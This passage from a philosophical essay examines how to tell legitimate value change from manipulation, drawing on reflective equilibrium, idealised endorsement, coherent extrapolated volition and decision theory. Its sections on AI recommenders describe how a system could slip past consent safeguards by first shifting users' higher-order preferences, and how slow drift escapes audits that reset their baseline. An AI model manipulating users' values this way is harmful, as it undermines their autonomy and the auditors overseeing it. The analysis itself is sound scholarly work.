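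Loving jazz is harmless, so if Daniel's change is acceptable and Elsa's is not, the reason must lie in the process. Ammann suggests that a legitimate process is marked by course correction and by self-determination, the extent to which the person directs the change herself. Daniel acted on his own suspicion that jazz was worth the effort (the philosopher Agnes Callard calls this aspiration) and could have given up at any time. Elsa may have chosen freely to attend the first few meetings, but the cult exploited her psychology to take that control away.

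Ammann concludes that Finley's value change is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. Nobody coerced Finley, but the platform chose the videos partly to make money, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use, which makes it harder to step back. Ammann offers the account as a starting point and wants to test it on parenting and education, where, as with Miriam and Judith, the person may be too young to direct much of the change.

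Helen seems to meet both marks, since she made each adjustment herself and could have stopped at any point. But unlike Daniel, she never aimed at the value she ended up with, and Ammann's account leaves open how much that matters.

Her ability to correct her course also became less useful over time. Suppose she reviews her life once a year, and her chance of turning back is 10% while all her old concerns remain and falls in proportion as they fade. If they shrink by a twentieth of their original strength each year, she has about a 55% chance of turning back during the first ten reviews. If she doesn't turn back then, her chance over the next ten is only about 24%. These invented figures illustrate how someone can keep the same freedom to stop while losing her reasons to use it. In the extreme case, Ruth could have an off switch for her electrode and never want to press it. A test of course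 correction must therefore check whether anything in the person could still move her to use the control.

### The hanging bridge

One commenter objected to Ammann that some good changes can't be corrected midway. He compared them to crossing a hanging bridge, where stopping in the middle risks injury. He would accept such a change if the person now and a wiser future version of that person would both endorse it, even though it fails Ammann's test.

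Ammann agreed that people are sometimes better off if they can commit to continuing for a while. But she doubted that there is a single wiser self to consult, and she asked how anyone could know in practice what that self would accept. She described her criterion as limited in ambition because it rules out some changes that would have been good. For example, it forbids pressing a button that would magically make everyone peaceful, unless people could back out. She preferred to give up those changes because she thought abandoning legitimacy risked something much worse.

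Her caution makes sense for a button that changes everyone at once, but the objection has a more direct answer when only one person changes. A woman who has seen the bridge, knows how long it is and decides to cross has exercised control before stepping onto it. Someone who enters a month's treatment for addiction and asks the staff not to let her leave early has done much the same. Control beforehand and a review afterwards could partly make up for the lack of control during the change. This only works if she can see where the bridge leads, which Helen couldn't, although she could turn back at any point.

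### Blocking legitimate change

Ammann also thinks that preventing a legitimate change can harm people. A society that stopped people from pursuing new interests would be authoritarian even if it left their present values alone. Drawing on John Stuart Mill, she adds that people should protect their ability to change their minds because they have often been wrong about what is valuable.

This harm can occur without anyone forbidding anything. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of "value collapse", in which an explicit measure of a value gradually replaces the value. For example, a student who cares about learning starts to use her grade average to decide what to attend to, so she pays less attention to curiosity and wisdom, which the average doesn't capture. Because she no longer notices them, she can't notice that the average leaves them out. An AI assistant could have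 a similar effect if it recommended hobbies that suited a man's existing tastes so well that he never came across anything he might learn to value.

One critic of this argument claimed that our ultimate values are exactly the things we don't want to change, and that what Ammann calls value change affects only the means to them. If that is right, keeping someone's ultimate values fixed doesn't harm them. But the critic conceded that people are often confused about which of their values are ultimate, so anyone who keeps values fixed before sorting that out may preserve the wrong ones.

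Helen's story is a better example of this risk than of illegitimate change. At first she judged her evenings by how restful they were, which was reasonable for a tired musician. That standard came to determine what she noticed, and by fifty she noticed little besides restfulness. Each year's change seems legitimate, but together the changes have blocked any further change. If the drug company planned this, its worst offence may be closing off her future development, which an account based only on how she acquired her present values would miss.

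### Preferences about how preferences change

Another approach is to ask people which kinds of influence they accept. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish second-order preferences from "preference-change preferences", which concern how preferences form. Someone who wishes he liked mushrooms has a second-order preference. If he is willing to acquire the taste by cooking them but not through subliminal messages, he also has a preference-change preference. A method that violates this second preference is objectionable even if it gives him the taste he wanted.

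In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) suggest that a recommender could predict how an item would change a user's preferences and ask permission before showing it. They compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content before they see it. The proposal respects differences between people, since one person might welcome being drawn into jazz by a stream of videos while another would hate the idea.

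The authors recognize that a recommender could get around their safeguard by first changing people's second-order preferences and then changing their ordinary preferences with their consent. The authors think second-order preferences are more stable, but they don't know how hard it would be to shift them. A recommender could also start by changing people's preference-change preferences. Helen's company might spend five years persuading her that only anxious people worry about where their tastes come from. She would then sincerely approve of methods she would have refused at thirty.

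We could require that a person's preference-change preferences also change only in ways she accepts. The company then couldn't use hypnosis to install the new attitude in Helen if she objects to hypnosis. But if she accepts persuasion by friendly magazine articles, each article may loosen her standards slightly, as each pill loosened Gandhi's. Adding higher-order preferences only recreates the problem at a higher level. Holding her to the standards she had at thirty would prevent this loosening, but it would give her earlier self a permanent veto. Judith, whose parents taught her to fear doubt, might then remain bound by a rule against ever listening to critics.

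### The four axes and the slow path

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four axes along which definitions of manipulation by AI systems vary and points out problems with each, but doesn't settle on one definition. Gradual manipulation can be harder to detect along some of these axes than others.

**Incentives.** A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. Slowness doesn't remove this incentive and may strengthen it. A recommender can't get anyone addicted in a single step, but one that optimises over many steps might. A single recommendation may not reveal the incentive, so investigators have to examine the whole training setup. They should also examine how the company chooses which version of the system to keep. Even if each version optimises only for short-term reward, engineers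 who repeatedly keep the most profitable one may unintentionally select for long-term influence.

**Intent.** Carroll and colleagues say that a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This definition is meant to separate systematic patterns from accidents. A system that changes people's values slowly can fall outside it if the direction of change comes from many small selections and no part of the system represents the end result. Researchers also disagree on how to measure intent in such systems.

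**Covertness.** Carroll and colleagues hold that influence is persuasion if the person is aware of it and meaningfully assents to it, and coercion if she is aware of it but doesn't assent. By this rule Zaire's advertisers coerced her, which seems wrong, since nobody limited her choices. The rule also favours slow influence, because a person who knowingly accepts each small step counts as persuaded. A slow path would fail the test only if the rule also required her to know where the steps are leading.

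To measure harm, we have to compare the person with how she would otherwise have been. Using her initial state as the baseline would make every change suspect, including what she learns from the news. Carroll and colleagues therefore discuss comparing her with the "natural shifts" she would have undergone without the system. They admit that choosing this baseline involves value judgments, since "without the system" could mean a random feed, a competitor's product or no platform at all.

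How often auditors reset the baseline matters just as much. Suppose a system moves a user's attitude by one point a month on a 100-point scale, beyond any natural shift, and auditors flag differences of more than five points. If they start afresh each month from the user's current attitude, they find a one-point difference every time and never flag it. If they compare her after five years with the person she would have become without the system, they find a 60-point difference and flag it. They must still decide whether the difference is a harm, and by then the user may call it an improvement.

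Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users in advance what they want, such as how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and asking them after a change whether they approve of it. To catch slow drift, a platform would also have to keep the old answers and show them to the user years later, while she still cares enough about her earlier wishes to act on them. The platform may not want to do this because, as the researchers note, its interests directly conflict with some of those wishes.

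## Reflective equilibrium and idealised endorsement as tests

If we ask people what they want before a change and whether they approve of it afterwards, we learn only what they think at those two times. We might have more reason to trust their answers if they had first compared them with their other beliefs, or if they had known more and reasoned better. Philosophers have developed both ideas in detail, mostly for other purposes, and either could serve as a test of whether a change in values is growth.

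### Revising judgements and principles together

Reflective equilibrium is the state in which a person's particular judgements, general principles and background beliefs fit together after the person has revised each in light of the others. John Rawls described it in 1971 as a method for moral and political philosophy, but many people do something similar in everyday life, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* points out.

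Suppose Tessa believes that breaking a promise is wrong because it hurts the person who relied on it. She promised her grandmother never to publish her grandmother's letters. Her grandmother has died, and a publisher wants to buy them. Her principle allows her to sell, since nobody would be hurt, but she is sure that selling would be a betrayal. She therefore revises the principle and now believes that a promise gives someone a claim, which lasts until that person gives it up. The new principle conflicts with another of her judgements. She had also promised her grandfather to keep his clock wound, and she stopped after his funeral because she thought it no longer mattered. She can't find a relevant difference between the clock and the letters, so she starts winding the clock again.

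Tessa's judgement about the letters changed her principle, and her principle then changed her judgement about the clock. She has also acquired a value, because she now cares about keeping faith with the dead for its own sake.

Rawls wanted the process to start from "considered judgements", which people make when they are reasonably well informed, calm and have nothing to gain. If Tessa badly needed the publisher's money, she should distrust any sudden conviction that her grandmother wouldn't have minded.

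So far Tessa has only tidied up the opinions she began with, which Rawls called a narrow equilibrium. He and Norman Daniels preferred a wide one, in which she would also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and relevant theories, such as those about whether anyone can harm the dead. She might find that the letters troubled her because they were private, not because of the promise, and let the clock stop again. In the newer encyclopedia entry, *Reflective Equilibrium*, Carl Knight explains that any judgement may change in the wide version. He calls its pure form impossibly demanding because there is always another principle or argument to consider.

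### Coherent people with monstrous values

The method suggests that a change in values is progress if it results from such revision, or at least survives it. Ruth's change would survive it, because at fifty she could reflect for years and still want only the pleasant feeling. But surgery produced that desire. We could require a change to result from revision, which would exclude Ruth's change and include Tessa's. But few people acquired their horror of cruelty by revising their principles, so a usable test has to accept some values because they survive later revision, and then it is hard to exclude Ruth's.

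Coherence is also easier with fewer values. A woman with ten values has 45 pairs that might conflict, a woman with two has one pair, and Ruth has none. If we judged values only by how well they fit together, we would favour people who had stopped caring about most things.

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath raised a more general objection in 2010. If reflective equilibrium accepts any considered judgement as a starting point, someone might calmly begin with the judgement that people ought to kill at random, adjust his principles to fit, and end up with values in perfect equilibrium.

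Random killing is awkward for his defenders because it frightens people, and Rawls's method requires judgements made without fear. A killer who believes in the method therefore has some reason to restrain himself. But this rules out only cruelty that disturbs reflection, so a society could still torture a few prisoners in secret if everyone else stayed as calm as before.

Knight compares people with such starting points to a scientist so committed to creationism that she reaches unreasonable conclusions while apparently following proper procedure, and we wouldn't blame the procedure for that. This is a fair defence of the method when people's starting judgements are mostly decent. It helps less with a test for manipulation, which has to work on people whose starting judgements are in doubt. Baumberger and Brun require coherence, but also that enough of the resulting commitments have some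 credibility of their own. That would exclude the killer, but somebody has to judge which commitments are credible, and Helen would give different lists at thirty and at fifty.

Rawls also allowed people to discard judgements they make with hesitation. Knight imagines a man on the far right who still feels a faint pull towards equality and liberty, and suggests that discarding his hesitant judgements could make the distortion worse. The same applies to Simon, whose cult taught him that doubt is a sin. If any of his old views survive, he probably holds them hesitantly, and a test for manipulation should include them.

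A serious search for equilibrium would still catch some mistakes. Each of Armstrong's successive selves revised his judgements to fit a principle, but never the reverse. If one of them had treated his love of children as evidence against valuing rocks equally, the series might have ended there.

### Advice from an improved self

Idealised endorsement is the approval a person would give if she were better informed, clearer-headed or otherwise improved. In the 1980s the philosopher Peter Railton used this idea to explain what is good for someone. He imagined a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A version of Lonnie who knew all the facts vividly and made no errors of reasoning would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids instead. This idealised Lonnie acts as an adviser, and Railton's test is what he would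 want for the actual Lonnie rather than for himself. For example, he would want Lonnie to carry a phrasebook, even though he knows everything and has no use for one.

The test seems to work well for Helen at thirty. Her adviser knows where the restful evenings lead and would presumably tell her to stay in the quartet, even though each step looks harmless. But Helen at fifty also has an adviser, who starts from her later values and may recommend a stronger drug. The two advisers would agree if full information led everyone to the same values, but Railton's account doesn't guarantee this.

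Connie Rosati and David Sobel argued in the 1990s that no single improved version of a person could weigh all the lives open to that person. To know what a life is like, the improved self may have to live it with the outlook that belongs to it. Nobody can combine the outlook of a villager who has never met an unbeliever with that of a well-travelled diplomat, because the diplomat's memories would destroy the villager's innocence. If the improved self lives the two lives in turn, the first will affect how she experiences the second. She could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but then her character at the end would affect how she compared the lives.

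The difficulty is especially severe for wireheading. An adviser who has only read about Ruth's electrode does not know how the stimulation feels, which a hedonist thinks is the decisive information. If the adviser tries it, she may want nothing else afterwards, and it would be hard to tell whether she had discovered how good the feeling is or lost the ability to compare it with anything else.

David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone who thinks value depends on our attitudes should idealise those attitudes. We trust a careful person with a good watch to tell the time because the time doesn't depend on what anybody thinks, and care helps her get it right. If things are good for people only because people want them, there is no independent fact for the adviser to get right. Lonnie's correction is easy to justify because he wanted to feel better and chose a poor means, but that reason doesn't justify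 changes in what he cares about for its own sake.

A defender of these tests can answer that we already give our calmer and better-informed judgements more authority than our hasty ones. Most of us usually do, but someone might think she saw her brother's worth most clearly when she was frightened for him, and that she forgets it when she is calm. If ordinary practice settles which judgements have authority, she should trust the one she made while frightened.

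### Improving everyone together

Coherent extrapolated volition, the goal for a powerful AI that Armstrong was criticising, applies idealised endorsement to the whole of humanity. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asks what people would want under idealised conditions.

- **They knew more.** Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in this sense he wants box B.
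- **They thought faster.** This also covers thinking more cleverly.
- **They were more the people they wished they were.** Fred intends to kill Steve out of hatred, but he hopes to outgrow hatred and would be horrified if he looked back without it. His extrapolated wish is not to kill Steve.
- **They had grown up farther together.** People change in one another's company, so the AI shouldn't imagine each of them deciding alone in a padded cell.
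- **The extrapolation converged.** Where humanity's wishes depend on decisions it hasn't yet made, the AI should leave the options open.
- **Their wishes cohered.** This isn't a majority vote. A strong, clear preference held by 10% might balance a weak, muddled one held by 60%.
- **The extrapolation proceeded as they wished.** It would count only the desires and traits that people want it to count.
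- **The interpretation did too.** The procedure could therefore rewrite or replace itself.

Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. At a short distance, she would readily agree once it was explained. At a long distance, she would find the wish incomprehensible. He wants the AI to require far more agreement and predictability before promoting something than before preventing it. For example, if our distant successors would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't follow, that might be a good reason not to destroy the cheesecake we have, but a poor reason to fill our lives with it.

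He sets a stricter rule for ordinary helpers: a person shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people extrapolate badly and are too fond of running other people's lives. By this rule, Helen's old friend in the quartet could warn her at thirty-five that she was on course to lose her music, since Helen would probably have recognised the danger. But the friend couldn't claim to act for an improved Helen who disagreed with the real Helen about everything.

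### Choosing among improved selves

There are many ways to improve a person, and the resulting selves may disagree. One improved Helen might have more imagination, another more detachment. A Helen who knew everything would need a mind so much larger than a human one that she might recommend things that made no sense to us. We would have to decide whether she had better judgment than the actual Helen or had just become a different creature.

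The facts alone don't determine which improvements to make. Helen can learn from them what will happen if she leaves the quartet, but not how much weight to give consistency when it conflicts with a strong feeling.

We could instead use the procedure that the actual person prefers, but people are often as divided about how to reflect as about anything else, and their preferences can be mistaken. Judith, who grew up sick with fear whenever she doubted, might choose a procedure that never consults critics. It would be odd to correct all her other attitudes but exempt that one.

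To use the procedure her improved self would choose, we first need to know how to improve her. Requiring the improved self to approve of the procedure that produced her doesn't help much, because many procedures would pass. Simon's sleepless nights and Ruth's operation would both pass, since Simon and Ruth are grateful for them.

A more modest plan would improve people a little at a time, with each improved self choosing the next improvement. The first few choices are fairly easy, such as getting enough sleep and correcting plain errors of fact. After that, the plan depends on stepwise endorsement, and Gandhi could endorse every small change and still end up committing murder.

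Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* accepts that some wishes won't cohere. In its example, an AI should stop something from destroying everybody but leave people to disagree about pizza toppings. If a method of extrapolation found that people didn't coherently want even to survive, Arbital would call the method silly. This is sensible, but it means using our present judgements to decide which idealisations to trust. Arbital also warns against trying a dozen versions until one gives acceptable answers, because that version would probably have unnoticed flaws.

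### The same stories in two orders

Even a single, apparently fair procedure can lead to different values. Twin sisters, Iris and Cora, leave school unsure whether they owe more to their families than to strangers. Over the next few years they hear the same four true stories. In two, loyalty to family looks admirable. A man gives up a good job to nurse his father, and a refugee survives because a cousin hides her. In the other two, loyalty to family does harm. A hospital official moves his nephew up a waiting list and a stranger dies, and a headman lets his relatives drink first during a drought while other people's children fall ill.

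Iris hears about the son and the cousin first, and concludes that people should look after their own. When she later hears about the official and the headman, she decides that they abused their positions, which loyalty never required. Cora hears about the official and the headman first, and concludes that equal need deserves equal help. When she later hears about the son and the cousin, she admires them for helping someone in need, and thinks a stranger would have deserved just as much help. Each sister now has principles that fit her judgements about all four stories, and neither believes anything false about what happened.

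A simple model shows how more reflection can make such values stable without making them agree. Suppose a woman's leaning starts at 0 and each story moves it one point towards loyalty or impartiality. Once her leaning reaches two points in either direction, she has a settled principle and explains away any story that seems to contradict it. Two stories of each kind can come in six orders.

| Order of the stories | Where she ends |
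|---|---|
| Loyalty, loyalty, impartiality, impartiality | Settled on loyalty |
| Impartiality, impartiality, loyalty, loyalty | Settled on impartiality |
| Any of the other four orders | Undecided, at 0 |

If she is undecided, she goes over the stories again in a random order. Her chance of still being undecided after ten rounds is (2/3)¹⁰, or about 2%. The stable view she reaches is as likely to favour loyalty as impartiality. People don't follow this rule exactly, but there is some evidence that order matters even to experts. Knight cites a 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman in which the order and wording of cases affected professional philosophers' judgements, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect.

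Both sisters pass the test of reflective equilibrium, so passing it can't show that moving from Iris's values to Cora's would be progress. The test also can't rule out a manipulator who tells no lies. An uncle who wanted Iris to prioritise her family would only have to choose which stories she heard first. The drug company could do the same with its advertisements.

We could make the test stricter by asking whether people would still hold a value if they had heard the same evidence in a different order. If people who began from many different starting points and heard the evidence in many different orders all came to hold the value, the order couldn't explain why. Researchers can ask large numbers of people in surveys which values they consider wiser, but their agreement means less if they all grew up with the same stories.

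People can also converge on a value for a bad reason. Perhaps almost anyone who tried Ruth's electrode would end up wanting nothing else, whatever they had valued before. Arbital similarly argues against relying on a prediction of what civilisations will think in a thousand years, because everybody might accidentally have blissed themselves out while altering their own brains. We would need to know what drew people to the same value and whether they could still have rejected it.

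Partial agreement may be enough for some purposes. Iris and Cora differ about how much to do for their relatives, but both condemn the headman. If almost every well-informed version of Helen at thirty would refuse to trade her children for a pleasant feeling, whichever route led to that version, that is a strong reason to warn her, even if those versions disagree about how she should live.

Trusting long reflection is reasonable for someone with no firm views, who will gain if the paths converge and lose nothing if they don't. But Cora, who is already devoted to helping strangers, could lose that devotion because of the order in which she happened to read some books, and by her present values this would be a real loss.

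### A fair procedure has to exclude manipulation

Suppose the cult gives Simon a month to reflect on his faith, but the leaders choose his reading, keep him tired and sit in on his conversations. Nobody outside the cult would trust the result, because the month itself is manipulative. A fair procedure therefore has to exclude manipulation, so we can't define manipulation as influence whose results wouldn't survive a fair procedure. That definition would be circular.

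We might break the circle by finding a sign of manipulation that doesn't mention fairness. For example, we could suspect any method that would have worked whatever value it was promoting, as flattery and electrodes would. But people come to love whichever town they grow up in, and few would call that manipulation. A brilliant novel that made its readers selfish because of what it contained would pass this test, yet we might still disagree about whether it had enlightened or corrupted them.

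Because of this circularity, the procedure can't define manipulation, but we may still be able to use it as a test. We can begin by excluding clear cases of manipulation from the procedure, such as lying to people or operating on them in secret. We can then use it to consider harder cases, such as guilt and targeted advertising, and revise the list of exclusions. Early makers of thermometers worked in a similar way, since they had no reliable thermometer to check their work against. They began with rough judgements of hot and cold, built instruments that mostly agreed with them, and then used the instruments to correct some of the judgements.

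This is a search for reflective equilibrium about influence. Daniels adds a safeguard, the independence constraint, which says that a background theory should have some support apart from the judgements it is meant to justify. For example, researchers can measure how lack of sleep affects people's reasoning about subjects unrelated to religion, which gives us a reason to distrust what Simon concluded when he was exhausted, whether or not we like his faith. If our only evidence that he reasoned badly was that he stayed in the cult, we would be assuming what we wanted to prove.

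The circularity becomes a problem when the people in dispute disagree about which cases are clear. Simon may believe that sleeplessness clears the mind and that outsiders who criticise his group are the real manipulators. He can then design a careful procedure that excludes those outsiders, and it will confirm his faith. We can show him the research on sleep, but if he rejects that too, nothing in his procedure will change his mind, even though we may still have good reasons to distrust the procedure.

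Critics such as Peter Singer complain that wide reflective equilibrium is nearly empty, because it can absorb any objection as one more thing to consider. T. M. Scanlon, whom Knight quotes, replies that the method forbids anyone to declare a class of considered judgements justified, or to exclude one, before the process begins. This is a good rule for arguments between philosophers, but it is awkward for a test of manipulation, because we would want to exclude in advance a judgement that somebody installed with an electrode.

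### New facts and new values

We might count a change in values as progress only if new facts drove it, since it is often easier to settle whether something is true than whether a procedure is fair. This test is stricter than Arbital's account, which treats learning facts as one sign of a valid change in moral beliefs, alongside considering more arguments and understanding oneself better. Someone who comes to care about pigs after learning how much they can suffer would pass, but Ruth and Noah would fail because nobody told them anything before operating on them.

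The proposal has trouble with the distinction between means and ends. Someone who likes chocolates will stop reaching for a box on learning that it is empty, but will still like chocolates. If facts only ever correct our means in this way, they never change what we care about for its own sake, and the proposal implies that no change in those ends is progress.

One reply is that people don't clearly separate what they value as a means from what they value as an end. Martin has worked his family's farm for thirty years. He loves it, and he has always believed that his father wanted him to keep it. Then he finds letters in which his father says that he hated the farm and hoped his son would sell it, and over the following months Martin stops caring about the place. There may be no clear answer to whether he had loved the farm for its own sake or as a way of honouring his father, because he never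 had any reason to separate the two.

If so, facts can change people's values, and the proposal isn't empty. But it becomes much less precise, because we can't separate a correction of Martin's means, which would count as progress, from a change in his ends, which wouldn't. Arbital gives an example in which the new fact is about the person himself. A man wants to outlaw green shoes and believes he acts out of goodness. If he saw a record of his own emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear them, and he would change his mind. He may have been wrong about his reasons, or he may have valued something and then given it up.

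The proposal is also too strict. Daniel learned to love jazz by listening closely, and a new father comes to love his daughter by looking after her. Neither change depends mainly on a fact that someone could have written down beforehand. We could say that Daniel learned what jazz is like, but then Ruth also learned what the electrode is like, so the proposal no longer excludes her.

Facts are more useful for discrediting a change in values than for certifying one. If Owen would reject his concern for strangers once he knew its history, he would fail Christman's test. That would count against the way he acquired the concern, though perhaps not against the concern itself. If he would pass, we have ruled out only one problem, because a person who knows only truths may still have heard them in an order that someone else chose.

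### Whether there is anything to approach

"Progress" suggests movement towards something. Moral realists think there are moral truths that don't depend on what anybody believes or wants, so people's values can move closer to them or further away. Anti-realists deny that there are such truths. Knight explains that some philosophers, such as David Brink, treat reflective equilibrium as a source of evidence about objective moral truth. Rawls was more cautious and called it a kind of psychology that doesn't presuppose any such truth.

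For a realist, a manipulated person can make moral progress. If strangers matter nearly as much as neighbours, the surgeon brought Noah's values closer to the truth, although he wronged Noah by doing it. A sincere and careful thinker can also end up further from the truth than she began. Realists can explain convergence well, since people responding to the same truth should tend to agree. But they need a way to recognise that truth without simply trusting the values they already have. It is easier to call the abolition of slavery progress than to derive a general test for progress from it.

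Anti-realists have to say whose standards measure progress. Arbital offers a view on which "right" refers to what an improved version of the speaker would want. The reference depends on the mind she has when she speaks, so altering her mind later doesn't change what she meant. Ruth at thirty can then be correct in calling her future life bad. But if Ruth at fifty calls it good, she may also be correct, because her words refer to what an improved version of her later self would want.

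Others would say that reflection partly forms a person's values as well as uncovering them. On this view, if Iris's improved selves disagree, she has to decide which to listen to, because there is no fact about which is the real one. She could even reject values that all of them shared. She can still make mistakes, for example about what her choices will lead to, but at some point there is nothing further to check. This seems to match how people often experience hard decisions. But it offers little protection against the drug company, which would be happy for Helen to believe she was creating herself each time she accepted one of its suggestions.

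A realist can grant that both twins reflected well and still hold that at least one is mistaken about what people owe their relatives. This gives each twin a reason to keep listening to the other. An anti-realist may say that neither is mistaken, in which case Cora has no such reason unless she wants to understand her sister or cares about being able to change her mind.

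## Formal models of choice when values change

In standard decision theory, a person chooses by combining her beliefs with her values. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella should consider how likely rain is and how much she minds getting wet or carrying the umbrella. But some choices change a person's values. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018) describes trying for more than ten years to decide whether to adopt a child. He valued time with friends more than time spent as a parent, but he had seen this ranking reverse in friends who had children and thought his might too. If so, his present values count against adopting and his later values count in favour.

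Anyone who writes down a formal model has to specify whose values go into it, which makes this difficulty explicit but doesn't remove it.

### One choice and several answers

Suppose Vera has three periods of life left and can spend each on activity A or activity B. By her initial values, A is worth 10 points per period and B is worth 2. If she takes up B, her values will change immediately, and by her new values A will be worth 1 and B will be worth 15.

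| Values used to judge | Staying with A | Changing to B |
|---|---|---|
| Initial values | 30 | 6 |
| Later values | 3 | 45 |
| Values held at the time | 30 | 45 |

The change is bad by Vera's initial values and good by her later ones. Scoring each period by the values she holds at the time and adding up the scores may seem a fair compromise, because she judges each period as she lives through it, but it favours whatever values are easiest to satisfy. Under this rule, if Vera could acquire a passion for gravel worth 20 points a period, she should acquire it.

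Whether she should change can also depend on how many periods she has left. Suppose she needs one period to get used to B and still rates it at 2 during that time. Over three periods, changing scores 2 + 15 + 15 = 32 and staying scores 30, so she should change. Over two periods, changing scores 2 + 15 = 17 and staying scores 20, so she should stay.

The numbers in the table would be the same whether B is Ruth's electrode or listening to jazz, so no formula that uses only those numbers can approve of the jazz and reject the electrode. To separate them, we would have to add something about how the change happens or how B affects Vera's ability to change again.

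Judging a choice by later values leads to trouble even in ordinary decisions, because each option can produce values that favor the other. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Cheragh is thinking of writing a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise so much that she will wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards, which the novel would have met, and she will wish she had written it.

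In another example, Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of an aggressive cancer at about age forty. If she waits three months, her child won't have this risk. But if she conceives now, she will probably love that child so much that she wouldn't exchange it for any other. She would then be sincerely glad she hadn't waited, but few people would think this a good reason to conceive now.

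A popular test for nudges asks whether people end up better off by their own judgement. The philosopher L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein raised the same worry about this test in 2019, because a nudge can change the values people judge by.

### Letting the first self decide

In Parfit's example, a young Russian wants his initial values to decide what happens to the land, so he makes his wife promise never to let his older self take it back. Beck (1989) reports in *Parfit and the Russians* that Parfit thinks the wife is right to refuse her middle-aged husband's request. On this view, a promise is made to a self rather than to a whole person. Only the self she made the promise to could release her from it, and that self is gone, much as if he had died.

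Beck objects that the same view implies that people can't bind anyone else by their promises. If the older man is a different self, the young man had no right to give away the older man's inheritance. Parfit would have to explain why the change of self stops the older man from releasing his wife from her promise but doesn't stop the young man from binding the older man.

The wife has changed too. Beck supposes that about twenty years have passed, long enough for her connections to her younger self to weaken considerably. If she is now a new self, she is no longer bound by the young woman's promise. If she is only partly new, she may still be partly bound by it, but her husband also keeps some of his old memories, traits and projects, and so keeps some right to release her. Beck adds that if the loss of his ideals really resembles death, she is now his widow, and couldn't revoke the document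 even if she wanted to, because it allows only his wife to do that.

These objections weaken the argument from promises, but they don't show that the older man should have the land. Someone might side with the young socialist because the peasants need the land, but then the justice of his cause matters more than the fact that his values came first. We can test this by reversing the story. A young landowner expects to become a socialist, so he signs a document that will keep the land from the peasants and asks his wife never to revoke it. Anyone who would hold the wife to the first promise but not the second isn't relying on a general rule that initial values should win.

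### Values a person cannot yet appreciate

Vera's table assumes that she knows how good B would be. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul argued that people often can't know this. Some experiences teach us what we couldn't have learned any other way, and some, which Paul calls "personally transformative", change what we care about. Having a child may do both. In a short essay, *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), Pettigrew gives emigration as another example. He cites research by the psychologist Anat Bardi which suggests that migrants' values shift to fit those of their new society.

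Paul asks readers to imagine a chance to become a vampire. Friends who have already done it say that it is wonderful, but that no human can understand what it is like. You can't imagine the life well enough to say how much you would value it, and your friends are judging it as vampires. Paul concludes that you can't choose rationally in the usual way, by imagining how each life would be for you and picking the better one. She suggests asking instead whether you want to discover what the new life is like and who you would become.

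An obvious reply is that Vera can use other people's experience to estimate how she would rate B. Suppose that 70% of people like her come to rate B at 15 and the other 30% come to rate it at 1. Her expected rating is 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 1 = 10.8 a period, slightly more than the 10 she gets from A. Pettigrew discusses this kind of reply and Paul's answer that such a choice would be inauthentic, because someone who picks a life from statistics about other people is not guided by her own view of how she wants to live.

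Paul's answer seems too strict for many decisions, since people sensibly choose medical treatments based on statistics. But the reply is also incomplete. In a survey of people with electrodes like Ruth's, nearly everyone would presumably give excellent ratings. Vera could then predict her later rating very accurately and still not know whether to be guided by it. Asking whether she wants to discover who she would become doesn't help much either, because a curious person might also want to discover who the electrode would make her.

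Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), objects to treating a major change in values as a single decision. People usually come to a new value gradually, guided by a poor but improving grasp of it. Callard says they act on "proleptic" reasons, which stand in for better reasons they don't have yet. Daniel, the man who taught himself to love jazz, might have begun listening because his friend admired it, knowing that this wasn't the best reason and hoping to find a better one in the music. If he succeeded, his later appreciation makes sense of the effort that produced it.

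This suggests that Vera's numbers leave out a person's doubts about her own ratings. An aspirant who rates B at 2 suspects that this is too low and wants to correct it, while Helen had no such suspicion about her pleasant feeling.

However, people can distrust their present values for bad reasons. A woman who has read a lot about electrodes might decide that her love of music shows how little she understands bliss. She could spend years training herself to care less about the viola, acting on a dim sense of something better, as Daniel did. If we deny that she is aspiring because there is nothing in that bliss worth learning to appreciate, we are judging the values she will end up with as well as how she acquires them.

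### Averaging the selves

Pettigrew's own solution is to treat a person as a group of past, present and future selves. The present self decides for the group until a later self takes over, and must consider the other selves' values. The value the group assigns to an outcome is a weighted average of the values its members assign to it.

Let w be the weight on Vera's initial values and 1 − w the weight on her later values. Staying with A scores 30w + 3(1 − w), and changing to B scores 6w + 45(1 − w). Changing scores higher if w is below 7/11, or about 64%. At equal weights, changing scores 25.5 and staying scores 16.5.

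This calculation uses Vera's later values to score the life in which she stays with A. But if she stays, the self with those values will never exist. In the Open for Debate essay, Pettigrew says that if he became a parent and his values changed, he would be a collective that included his later self, which suggests that the collective's membership depends on the choice. If we count only the selves who exist in each life, staying scores 30 whatever the weights, and changing scores higher only if w is below 5/13, or about 38%, so at equal weights Vera should now stay.

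The averages also require both selves to use the same scale. If Vera's later self is more effusive, her 15 may mean no more than an 8 from her earlier self. One way to avoid this is the zero-one rule, which scores each self's worst option 0 and her best option 1. With only two options, the initial self gives staying 1 and changing 0, while the later self does the opposite. Changing has the higher average if w is below one half. The rule removes the advantage of a more effusive self, but it also ignores any real difference in how much the choice matters to each self.

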